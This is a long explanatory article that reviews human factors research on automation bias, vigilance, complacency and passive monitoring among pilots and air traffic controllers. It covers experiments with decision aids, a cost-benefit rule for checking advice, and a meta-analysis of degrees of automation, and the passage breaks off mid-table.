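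A pilot who works out the aircraft's position from cues outside the cockpit is using what *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* calls a correspondence strategy, combining several fallible signs to judge the real world. A pilot reading displays depends more on coherence, or whether the readings are consistent with each other. A fire message is inconsistent with a normal engine temperature, but the crew will notice this only if they take in both.

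Relying on the message alone would be automation bias, which the lawmakers raised in their letter about SMART. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), describe it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people use a rule of thumb instead of carefully seeking and processing information. It leads to two kinds of error. One is the commission error, in which the crew follows wrong advice although other available information contradicts it, as when it shuts down the healthy engine.

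An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, an airliner may develop a slow fuel leak over the ocean, with a warning system that responds only when a tank is nearly empty. The crew could find the leak by comparing the fuel on board with the flight plan. If they rely on the warning system to catch fuel problems, they may not make that comparison until hours later.

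### Students flying with and without an aid

To show that an aid causes omission errors, researchers need to know how often people miss the same events without one. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that made this comparison with 80 students. Skitka also describes the experiment in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. The student had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half the students had an aid that announced each of these events and which button to press. The eight trials lasted a little more than an hour in all and included 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The experimenters had warned the students that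 the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

| What the aid did | Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. (Skitka's discussion gives the first group's accuracy as 65 per cent, but the average implies 59.) Any response to these events counted as noticing, even a wrong one. This scoring rule may be why the unaided students did so much better on them than on the 88 ordinary events, but it applied to both groups.

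When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six. Only one student never followed it, and almost a quarter followed it every time. The unaided students' figure of 6.0, calculated by subtracting their other scores from their total, suggests that these events were easy for anyone reading the instruments.

The aid still improved the overall score by five events in 100. It also failed 12 times in about an hour, which is far more often than anyone would accept in an airliner and should have made the students more suspicious of it than a pilot would be. But they were undergraduates with brief training, and nothing bad happened if they were wrong.

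### Airline pilots and the false engine fire

Professional pilots have more training and more reason to be careful. In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens replace most of the dials, on simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error.

The best-known event was a false engine-fire message. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. As they prepared, the researchers reminded them of five indicators of an engine fire besides such a message. During the flight, the engine and crew alerting system falsely reported a fire, and almost all the pilots shut down an engine.

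Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. The message may have made them believe at the time that they were seeing the usual signs of a fire, or they may have filled in the signs afterwards to make sense of what they had done. Either way, a pilot who sincerely reports having checked an aid's advice may be mistaken about what the check showed, so accident investigators need recordings as well as interviews.

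### Skipping the evidence, discounting it and failing to take it in

The engine-fire result does not show what the pilots did between reading the message and acting on it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) could follow that interval more closely, because their participants had to click on each reading to see it. These engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An aid diagnosed faults in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies, and the students had been trained to check its diagnoses against the readings.

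The first experiment was a first-failure trial, in which a previously reliable aid fails once without warning. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Seven of the 18 had skipped at least one of the readings they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but the other 11 had opened them all. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, apparently because something did not fit, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

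In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

- Six had not checked everything they needed to.
- Four had opened all the necessary readings but could not report them correctly.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid, followed it anyway and could not clearly explain why.

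Three of the four who misreported the readings said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were right, when it was actually much lower. The airline pilots similarly remembered signs that were not there. Here the questions came straight after the decision, so memories had little time to change. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

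Discounting, in which a person knows about the contrary evidence but gives it too little weight, therefore explained one of the 11 errors. Eleven errors are too few to estimate the proportions reliably, but Skitka reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In one of her studies, 70 students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine one while the gauges showed that engine two was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

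On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the students averaged 0.01. They generally chose whichever source was more reliable. Some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but as a group they did not favour the computer when they could see both kinds of evidence.

A written problem has no time pressure or joystick task, which makes weighing the evidence unusually easy. Still, both sets of results suggest that most commission errors begin with a failure to attend to the readings. If so, getting operators to take them in will help more than arguing with operators about how much to trust the computer.

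### Advice about ice

Aids can also differ in how much of the decision they leave to the pilot. In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared two aids for pilots flying in icing conditions. If ice makes the wing stall, the pilot has to lower the nose and add power. If ice makes the tailplane stall, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull back and usually retract the flaps. Either remedy can make the other problem worse, so a wrong diagnosis can be deadly.

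One aid, a status display, showed whether the ice was affecting the wing or the tailplane and left the response to the pilot. The other also recommended what to do, and a comparison condition had no aid. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the results, both aids considerably increased the number of correct decisions and responses when the information was correct. When it was incorrect, pilots did worse than they did with no aid. The difference in performance between correct and incorrect information was larger with the aid that recommended actions.

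The pilots could feel cues in the aircraft's motion and controls that contradicted the aid, and most of their errors came from following it anyway. A pilot with only a status display still has to work out a response, which gives another chance to notice that the diagnosis does not match the aircraft's behavior, but a recommended action removes that step.

Manzey and colleagues did not find the same pattern in their first experiment. The wrong diagnosis misled six of 14 students whose aid gave only a diagnosis, seven of 14 whose aid also recommended actions, and five of 14 whose aid would carry the actions out. With groups that small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The students, who worked with a life-support system, also had more time than a pilot whose aircraft is about to stall, so both results may be right. It seems reasonable to prefer a status display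 when a wrong action is hard to reverse, as long as pilots can choose the right response quickly enough without a recommendation.

### Conflict resolutions for controllers

Controllers who receive recommended actions may respond differently, because they already know a lot about the traffic. *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013) tested this in an FAA simulation with 12 certified controllers. The aid, developed by the research organisation MITRE, used predicted flight paths to suggest and rank changes of altitude, heading or speed that would resolve a conflict.

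The controllers worked in pairs on high-altitude sectors near Kansas City. In each 50-minute run, traffic grew from about 30 to 150 per cent of the level at which the FAA flags a sector as possibly too busy. In some runs neither controller had the resolution aid, in some only the associate controller had it, and in others both did. All the controllers had a conflict probe, which predicts conflicts, so the experiment tested what the suggested solutions added to those predictions.

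The suggestions led controllers to act sooner. For 22 conflicts that would have happened without intervention, controllers without suggestions gave their last path-changing instruction an average of 6.4 minutes before the expected loss of separation. With suggestions, the average was 9.0 minutes when the associate had the aid and 8.5 minutes when both controllers had it. In the crossing example, waiting two more minutes was enough to turn a gentle resolution into a tight one. Controllers' workload ratings did not change.

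The aid also gave bad advice, though the researchers had not planned this as a test of bias. In this airspace, westbound flights normally use even thousands of feet, such as 38,000 or 40,000, and eastbound flights use odd thousands. The software ignored this convention, and controllers disregarded suggestions that broke it. In one case, the controller looked at the suggested altitude, rejected it and sent the aircraft a different one 32 seconds after opening the menu. Hah and colleagues estimated that a suitable suggestion would have saved about 20 of those seconds.

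These controllers rejected wrong advice that the life-support students might well have followed. Controllers know the altitude convention by heart and can check a suggestion against it immediately, whereas the students had to open several readings and remember how they were related. The suggestions also appeared as a ranked list after the controller had opened a menu, so the controller was already thinking about that aircraft and had alternatives to compare. A suggestion that followed every convention but misjudged another aircraft's climb would be much harder to catch, and the simulation was not designed to test this.

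One controller commented that the aid "hurts your scan because you rely on it too much". The researchers recorded eye movements, which could have tested this, but did not include them in their results. Controllers' actions caused eight losses of separation: four without suggestions, three when only the associate controller had them, and one when both controllers did. The decline is encouraging, but eight events are too few to show that the aid made the traffic safer.

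### Choosing between a person and an AI system

In a cockpit, pilots may get advice from another person instead of an aid. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* ("Trust and automation bias"), compared the two sources of advice with 37 French student military pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators who had all flown real missions supporting ground troops.

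In each of 64 trials, a participant saw two aerial images of a possible target and had five seconds to choose one. One image was said to come from a soldier who guides aircraft from the ground, and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. A label rated each source as 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent reliable. The drone's images did not come from a working AI system, and the researchers had matched the pairs so that neither image looked more likely to be right.

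| Source with the higher stated reliability | Students choosing the human source | Operational aircrew choosing the human source |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 76% | 89% |
| Neither | 60% | 71% |
| AI | 37% | 28% |

Both groups mostly followed the reliability labels. When the labels were equal, the operational aircrew clearly preferred the human source. The students leaned the same way, but their result could have been due to chance. The researchers had expected the older and more experienced group to prefer the AI source, partly because participants in a 2012 study at an air base had relied more on an automated aid as the risk rose.

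Marchand and colleagues conclude that there was no automation bias. That is true if the term means preferring a machine to a person, but their experiment could not show whether pilots stop looking for evidence after receiving AI advice. Participants had no gauges to check and no correct image to find, so the label was almost the only useful information they had. The operational aircrew may also have preferred the soldier because they had worked with soldiers but never with the imaginary drone.

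The experiment shows that people can rely on an aid too little. When the drone had the higher stated reliability, choosing its image every time offered the better odds, but the operational aircrew chose the soldier's image 28 per cent of the time.

### When relying on an aid is sensible

Nobody can check everything, and a good aid is right nearly every time. It is therefore fair to object that much of what researchers call bias is a sensible use of limited attention. A simple rule makes the objection precise. Checking is worthwhile when

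p × q × L > c

An operator should check a recommendation when p × q × L is greater than c, where p is the probability that the advice is wrong, q is the probability that a check would reveal the error in time, L is the harm that this would prevent, and c is the burden of checking, including the effect of neglecting other tasks meanwhile. Suppose that c is 1 unit, q is 90 per cent and L is 500 units. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, the expected benefit of checking is 0.01 × 0.9 × 500, or 4.5 units, so the operator should check. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the benefit is only 0.45 units, so the operator should attend to other tasks.

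An operator who follows this rule will sometimes accept wrong advice from a very reliable aid. A commission error alone therefore does not prove bias, especially in an experiment that measures only the moment when the aid fails. The students in Skitka's experiment also scored higher overall with the aid. On average, each correct instruction added about 0.13 of a correct response and each failure removed about 0.52, so one failure cancelled the benefit of four correct instructions, but the aid was right about seven times for every failure. However, this calculation treats all mistakes as equal, and a mistake that causes a collision is more serious than others.

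To separate sensible reliance from bias, researchers need to know what operators lost and gained by checking less. If relying on an aid saves attention, people should do better at other tasks or find the work easier. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid were no better at the joystick task, and they did not find the work easier or report less effort. They also underestimated the aid, thinking that about 82 per cent of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still followed two thirds of its wrong instructions, although the gauges that contradicted them were on the same screen.

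Researchers can also compare the checks people make with the checks a task requires. Manzey and colleagues worked out which readings were necessary to confirm each diagnosis and which were merely useful. As the students gained experience, they seemed to check more efficiently, opening fewer of the useful readings but still about 93 per cent of the necessary ones. They checked slightly less when a diagnosis was harder to verify, which might also be sensible if the extra work was considerable.

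The rule cannot justify the failure of the students who opened every necessary reading but did not take it in, because they had already made the effort to check. Their failure is the clearest evidence that advice can distort how people process information, as well as lead them to collect less of it.

The false engine fire is harder to judge. Ignoring a real fire could destroy the aircraft, while an airliner can normally fly and land with one healthy engine shut down. A cautious pilot might therefore act on a doubtful message. Skitka found a general preference for action in a scenario study about a nuclear power plant. The 61 students favoured whichever source indicated that a shutdown was needed when the other showed nothing wrong. On a scale from −1 to +1, they leaned towards the computer by 0.36 when it indicated a shutdown, and towards the gauges by 0.38 when the gauges did.

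A simulator experiment could test whether pilots shut down an engine out of caution or because they trust the computer. Some pilots would get a false fire message, and others would get a real fire while the computer reports that the engine is normal. If pilots shut down the engine in both cases, caution is a better explanation than trust in the computer. But caution does not explain why pilots would skip a check that takes seconds, or remember signs of fire that were not there.

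### Accountability and a second crew member

In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors. Similarly, in Skitka's study, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

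These correlations do not show that airlines should instil a sense of responsibility. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. The pilots also described their feelings after the flights, when they may have had some idea of how well they had done. The researchers found no benefit when they imposed accountability, which was the part of the study that could establish a cause.

A second crew member seems a more practical safeguard, and airliners already have one. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, using the same joystick, gauges and map. Both students in each pair were responsible for monitoring, but one flew while the other solved multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions.

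Across all the crews, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors per crew, and having a second person did not significantly change either number. A parallel NASA study found that pairs of professional pilots made such errors too, although it had no solo pilots for comparison. Two people can both miss a problem if each assumes the other is checking, or if both accept the aid's explanation before looking at the gauges. The FAA relies on several groups of people to review its SMART tool's recommendations, so it should measure how many bad recommendations each group catches.

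Skitka also tried adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid and telling some students that they must check each one, but neither significantly reduced errors. Students who had omission and commission errors explained to them in advance followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce omission errors, probably because people can remember the warning when they receive a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to remember it when the aid gives no instruction.

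## How passive monitoring weakens attention

While an autopilot flies the aircraft or software keeps traffic apart, a pilot or controller may have no decisions to make for an hour. Their job during that time is to watch the system and notice if it goes wrong.

In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami became absorbed in a problem with a cockpit light. The autopilot had stopped holding the aircraft's altitude, and nobody noticed the slow descent in time to prevent a crash. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) gives this accident as an example of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which an operator who has been watching a system work loses track of the situation or of how to control it. The operator may then take longer to detect a failure, or may detect it and not know what to do.

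At least four processes can put an operator out of the loop.

| Process | What changes | When it tends to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decline | The operator gets worse at detecting rare signals | After a long time on watch |
| Complacency | The operator checks a reliable system less often than its possible failures warrant | When the system has a good record and other tasks need attention |
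| Mind wandering | The operator's thoughts turn to matters unrelated to the task | When the task is easy, familiar or monotonous |
| Weaker memory | The operator retains less about a situation that someone or something else produced | When the operator has made few of the decisions |

Complacency explains the L-1011 crew's mistake better than vigilance decline or mind wandering does, because the crew were busy and thinking about the aircraft. They had left the altitude to the autopilot and stopped checking it.

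### Vigilance decline

In the Second World War, airborne radar operators seemed to miss more submarines the longer they had been on watch. To investigate, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, and press a key whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) cites a similar result from a later study, in which detection fell by 15 per cent over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

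Signal detection theory allows two explanations. The watcher's sensitivity (d′) may fall, making a double jump harder to tell from a single one. Or sensitivity may stay the same while the watcher, having learned that signals are rare, wants stronger evidence before pressing the key. A break should help a controller whose sensitivity has fallen, but it would probably do less for one who has come to expect nothing, because that expectation is correct nearly all the time.

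It is hard to say how often vigilance decline causes problems at work. Gouraud and colleagues cite a review of NASA's incident database that found a probable vigilance failure in 77 per cent of the incidents where over-reliance on automation was a suspected factor. But *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) summarises a study of 33 controller incidents from the same database in which poor vigilance was a less common cause. When a controller had failed to monitor something, the cause was distraction by another task in 53 per cent of cases, high workload in 18 per cent and poor vigilance in only 12 per cent.

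Part of the difference may come from how incidents are labeled, since a "vigilance failure" in a report can mean only that someone was not watching, whatever the reason. Controllers in the 1990s also spent their shifts talking to pilots and issuing instructions, so few of them had long periods when they only watched. If software takes over more of that work, their incidents may more closely resemble those in the automation review.

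### Complacency and how often people look

In 1993 Parasuraman and colleagues tested whether people monitor a system less well once automation is monitoring it too. Their participants, who were not pilots, kept a symbol on target, managed fuel and watched for engine faults in a flight simulation. According to Gouraud and colleagues, participants who did all three tasks by hand detected more than 70 per cent of the faults. When automation took over the engine monitoring and sometimes failed, participants who still had the other two tasks detected substantially fewer. Participants whose only task was to supervise the automation showed no such decline.

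Participants supervised the automation well when it was their only task, even though that job was more monotonous. Boredom and tiredness therefore cannot explain why participants with other work supervised it less well. These participants seem to have shifted their attention to the other work because the automation appeared to be handling the engine monitoring.

A small calculation shows why this matters even if people never stop checking altogether. Suppose that an operator looks at a display at random moments, on average λ times a minute. The probability of looking at it at least once in a period of T minutes is

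P = 1 − e^(−λT)

Suppose also that a fault leaves 30 seconds to respond, so T is 0.5. An operator who looks six times a minute has a 95 per cent chance of looking in time, compared with 39 per cent for one who looks once a minute. Real scanning is more regular than this, and looking at a fault does not guarantee noticing it. Even so, both operators get the same results until the fault occurs, and the one who looks less often has more time for everything else.

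Experience is a poor guide to how often to check a very reliable system. Gouraud and colleagues note that people who work with systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. A pilot who flies 20,000 hours in a career has about one chance in 500 of seeing such a failure.

Professional controllers are also vulnerable. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers a conflict-detection aid in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which controllers and pilots would share responsibility for decisions. While the aid was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

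Gouraud and colleagues cite Metzger and Parasuraman, among others, for the finding that operators look less at raw information when automation is helping them. That would explain the missed conflict. It also matches the highlighting experiment by Bowden and colleagues, in which people who had learned to rely on highlighted labels often missed a conflict that had no highlighted label. But a single conflict is weak evidence of how often controllers would miss conflicts at work.

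Checking a reliable aid less often can be sensible, so it is not necessarily complacency. To call it complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have checked, and few experiments do this.

### What pilots think about while the automation flies

NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task. "When things go to plan, pilots get invited into the lull," Casner said in Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014).

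Casner and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler examined this more closely during the approach, the phase of flight before landing. Pilots followed a series of beacons at altitudes a controller gave them and reported their position along the way. At set times, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Gouraud and colleagues report that pilots were more likely to be thinking about unrelated matters when automation was high and they were not interacting with the system. The automation had given them time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended not to use it for that. Wandering thoughts also led people to forget reports they had been told to make.

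A daydreaming pilot may still notice a failure. In the 747 study, the researchers made airspeed indicators, altimeters and heading indicators fail, and Casner said that the pilots had "pretty good awareness" of the problems, though they were worse at working out what had gone wrong. But pilots in a simulator expect failures, and being asked a question every two minutes may have kept them more alert than on an ordinary transatlantic flight.

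People's minds wander between 24 and 60 per cent of the time, depending on the study. Gouraud and colleagues propose that mind wandering is part of how operators fall out of the loop. In their account, a reliable system leads the operator to put less effort into monitoring, and the spare attention goes to unrelated thoughts. The operator then becomes less responsive to the outside world. Electrical recordings of the brain show more alpha activity during mind wandering, a rhythm that seems to accompany the suppression of sights and sounds. As the operator takes in less, their understanding of the situation falls out of date. The task then makes less sense to them and holds their attention even less.

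Each step is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from people reading texts, driving or pressing buttons in a laboratory. Nobody has shown that the whole sequence happens in a cockpit or control room. Gouraud and colleagues also say that the order is uncertain. Complacency may free attention for wandering thoughts, wandering thoughts may make an operator more willing to trust the system, or boredom could cause both.

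The right remedy depends on whether complacency or mind wandering comes first. If complacency does, showing operators examples of the system's failures might keep them attentive. Those examples would do little if mind wandering comes first, because a pilot can know that the autopilot can fail and still be thinking about something else.

### Controllers who watch traffic without controlling it

People remember information better when they produce it themselves. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf showed this in 1978 with words that people either generated or read. A controller has to think about the surrounding aircraft before telling a flight to climb to 37,000 feet, but one who watches software give the same instruction sees only a number change on a label.

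Endsley and Rodgers found mixed results on how well controllers detect conflicts when they watch recorded traffic, though Gouraud and colleagues cite the study as evidence that they do it poorly. Twenty controllers at the Atlanta en route centre watched re-creations of 14 real errors in which a controller had let two aircraft get too close. Each re-creation showed the original radar picture, with the radio calls, for the ten minutes before the error. The recording stopped two minutes before the error and again when it occurred. Each time, the screen went blank, and the controllers marked every aircraft they could remember on an empty map and answered questions about each one.

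There were about 13 aircraft on average, and the controllers remembered 67 per cent of them. For the aircraft they remembered, they gave the correct altitude 60 per cent of the time, heading 48 per cent and speed 28 per cent. They did much better on the most important question, naming 86 per cent of the pairs that had lost separation or were about to.

The controllers were less good at seeing trouble in advance. Four of them watched each of the 14 recordings. Two minutes before the error, at least one controller named the two aircraft involved in only four recordings. In some of the others, there may have been little to see yet because the instruction that caused the error came later. But even at the moment of the error, at least one controller missed it in eight recordings.

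The study had no group of controllers who handled the same traffic themselves, so we cannot conclude from it that watching was the problem. Endsley and Rodgers compared their results with those of trainees who had controlled simulated traffic in a 1991 study. The trainees had less experience but did much better, getting 73 per cent of altitudes, 82 per cent of headings and 53 per cent of speeds right. However, the Atlanta recordings were unusually busy, and controllers in the study remembered less when there were more aircraft. Being in control also did not guarantee awareness, because in eight of the 12 errors for which there was a record, the controller responsible had not known that the error was happening.

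In *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, Willems and Truitt (1999) compared controlling traffic with only monitoring it. Sixteen controllers from 12 US centres each worked four 30-minute simulations of a fictional sector. They controlled the traffic in two simulations, and in the other two they watched aircraft that avoided each other without their help. In each condition, one simulation had light traffic, with an aircraft entering the sector about every two minutes, and the other had heavy traffic, with an aircraft entering every minute.

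In each simulation, a researcher telephoned six times with questions such as which of two aircraft was higher, and timed the answers. The radar screen stayed on, so the controllers could answer without having memorised anything, as long as they knew where to look.

Controllers who were watching heavy traffic took about twice as long to answer questions about the current traffic as they did in the other three conditions. They were not too busy to answer, since they picked up the telephone sooner and rated their workload lower than when they were controlling heavy traffic. After each simulation, they also matched aircraft labels to positions on the screen, and they got fewer right when they had only been watching. Yet they did not rate their situation awareness any lower. This is worrying because a controller who does not know they have lost track of the traffic has no reason to ask for help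 or look harder.

These controllers answered questions about the future, such as which aircraft would reach a certain point first, equally quickly in all four conditions. The simulations contained no conflicts, so the experiment showed slower access to some information but did not test whether controllers became worse at detecting conflicts.

Vigilance decline is unlikely to explain results from half-hour simulations. Willems and Truitt note that earlier radar and sonar studies had usually found it only after long periods, such as two hours, although at least one had found it sooner. A better explanation is that people remember others' decisions less well than their own. The controllers may also have been less motivated because they knew that no pilot would follow any plan they made.

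Some evidence suggests that people can understand a task without doing it by hand. In several experiments in the 1990s, controllers worked without the paper strips on which they normally noted the details of each flight. Although they were less involved with the traffic, they understood it as well as before or better, apparently because they had less work. The type of work probably matters. Writing on a strip is mostly record-keeping, whereas choosing a new heading for an aircraft requires a controller to understand the traffic around it. An aid that takes over the record-keeping should therefore weaken a controller's understanding less than one that takes over the decisions.

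### When an aid frees attention for something else

The strip experiments support a more general objection, that an aid that takes over one task should leave the operator more attention for other critical cues. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that situation awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles. If too much work harms awareness, an aid that removes some of that work should improve it.

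A lower workload helped people who still had a demanding job to do, but not people whose only job was to watch. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students who used the life-support aids did better at both their main task and a secondary one than students without an aid. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers also did better while their aid was reliable. But in Willems and Truitt's study, controllers who only watched heavy traffic had less work and worse awareness.

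Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, followed where the freed attention went. Their 16 controllers worked in teams of two, as is common in busy sectors. The radar controller talks to the aircraft, and the data controller plans ahead and helps with whatever is urgent. Each participant worked in both positions, with three levels of automation:

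- paper flight strips and no aid
- an electronic list of flights that indicated conflicts
- a conflict probe with a graphical display, on which controllers could try out a change of route before using it

With more automation, the data controllers looked less at the radar and more at the aid. In light traffic, teams with the full aid also spent longer on calls to the next sector. Willems and Heiney suggest that these teams had time to work out and discuss detailed plans. In heavy traffic, the radar controller needed immediate help, and the data controller turned back to the radar. The aid therefore freed attention for planning mainly when controllers already had some to spare. Controllers also said they trusted the aid least in heavy traffic.

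Willems and Heiney conclude in their abstract that more automation lowered situation awareness, but their detailed results are much less clear. As automation increased, controllers correctly answered fewer questions about the whole sector, such as which aircraft were not following their instructions, but this decline was not statistically significant. On questions about pairs of aircraft, controllers tended to respond faster with the full aid than with the electronic list, and about as fast as with paper strips.

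The experiment's results are weak evidence about passive monitoring. All the teams were still controlling traffic, even with the full aid, and the controllers were new to the aid after years of using paper strips. Some of the attention they gave it may have gone into learning how to use it. Practised users might look at the aid less, or trust it enough to check the radar even less.

Across these studies, people seem most likely to use their freed attention for other parts of the job when the aid is working and they have a specific task to do. The students with the life-support aids were required to do a second task. Casner and Schooler's pilots could have planned ahead, but nobody asked them to, and they often thought about something else. This is the reasoning behind prompts that give people something to do while they monitor.

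### Predicting when a controller will lose focus

A machine might be able to detect lapses in awareness that operators cannot notice themselves. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies that tried to measure or predict vigilance, mostly in simulated air traffic control. Twenty recorded electrical brain activity through scalp electrodes (EEG), 17 tracked eye movements, and 15 combined several kinds of measurement. Two thirds of the studies tested professional controllers, and the rest tested students or trainees.

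Sebastiani and colleagues had professional controllers in Italy supervise a 45-minute simulation of traffic around Munich in which software did most of the work. A program then classified changes in the controllers' vigilance from EEG recordings with up to 84 per cent accuracy. It was only slightly less accurate with two electrodes instead of 16, which matters because few controllers would agree to wear a full cap of electrodes for a whole shift.

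A monitor that is 84 per cent accurate would still raise many false alarms if lapses, like conflicts, are rare. For example, if a controller's attention lapsed for five minutes in every 100, and the monitor flagged 84 per cent of those minutes and 16 per cent of the others, only about one warning in five would be right.

A useful monitor would also have to tell whether a controller has too much to do or too little. Aich and colleagues point out that controllers perform worse in both states, and that current systems do not reliably tell them apart. The two need opposite responses. Handing more traffic to the software could help an overloaded controller, but would leave a bored one with even less to do.

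The review also found that traffic demand, time at the position, time of day and the passivity that comes with automation combine to affect vigilance. Existing models do not capture this combined effect well. Most of the studies had 10 to 30 participants, and the review found a substantial gap between laboratory results and tools that a control room could use.

That gap will be hard to close, because radar and radio recordings do not show lapses of attention. Investigators can see that a controller responded late, but not where the controller's attention was in the seconds before. Developers who want to train a model on real lapses therefore have very few labelled examples. For now, supervisors already have some of the most useful information if they know how long a controller has been at the position, what time of night it is and how little traffic there has been. They can use it to arrange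 a break without attaching electrodes to the controller.

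## Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

Software that helps controllers with conflicts can highlight the two aircraft, suggest a turn as well, or send the turn instruction directly to the crew. Many human factors researchers expect a higher degree of automation to give better results while the software works and worse results when it fails. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this trade-off to felling trees, because a taller tree falls harder.

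The usual explanation for why more automation might make failures harder to handle is that operators lose situation awareness as the software takes over more of the work. After years of relying on it, they may also have lost the skill to do the job by hand. If the effect is real, the most capable aid may not be the safest, even if it fails no more often than a simpler one.

### Ranking aids by degree

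To test the trade-off, researchers have to decide which of two aids is more automated. They look at which of the four stages each aid works at and its level, meaning how much of the work it does at that stage.

Wickens uses the example of a collision avoidance aid in a cockpit. A display of all nearby aircraft leaves the pilot to pick out the threat. A display that shows only the most threatening aircraft works at the same stage but at a higher level of automation. An aid that offers a choice, such as "climb or turn left", works at a later stage, and one that gives only the command to climb works at that same later stage but at a higher level.

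An aid has a higher degree of automation than another if it does more at the same stage, works at a later stage at the same level, or does more and works at a later stage. These rules don't measure how far apart two aids are, and they leave some pairs unranked. For example, one display might show only the most threatening aircraft, while another shows all the traffic and suggests several manoeuvres. The first does more of the assessment but less of the choosing, and there is no agreed way to decide which is more automated.

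Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite an FAA report on airlines that had based written policies on a simple ranking of automation levels. Several airlines stopped using the ranking after trying it, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management system on and off in many combinations that don't fit it.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) describe trying to rank six realistic nuclear power plant scenarios by how automated they were. They counted how often and for how long automatic devices acted, and how much the operators did by hand, but could get almost any ranking depending on the formula they used. An experiment avoids this problem by changing one aid and keeping everything else the same, but a designer who wants to apply the result to a whole cockpit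 or control room still has to deal with it.

### What 18 experiments found

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covering 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave the size of their effects, so the researchers used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the aids once by degree of automation and once by result, treating two results as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

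They compared the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, it is

τ = (C − D) / N

Here N is the number of pairs of aids, C is the number of pairs in which the aid with more automation had the higher result, and D is the number in which it had the lower one. Tau is 1 if performance improves with each increase in automation and −1 if it worsens with each increase. Three aids make three pairs, so if the aid with more automation had the higher result in two pairs and the lower result in the third, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Ties require a correction, which gives a tau of 0.82 when the most automated of three aids does best and the other two are tied.

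The researchers then averaged tau across the experiments, giving each one equal weight.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the aid worked | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
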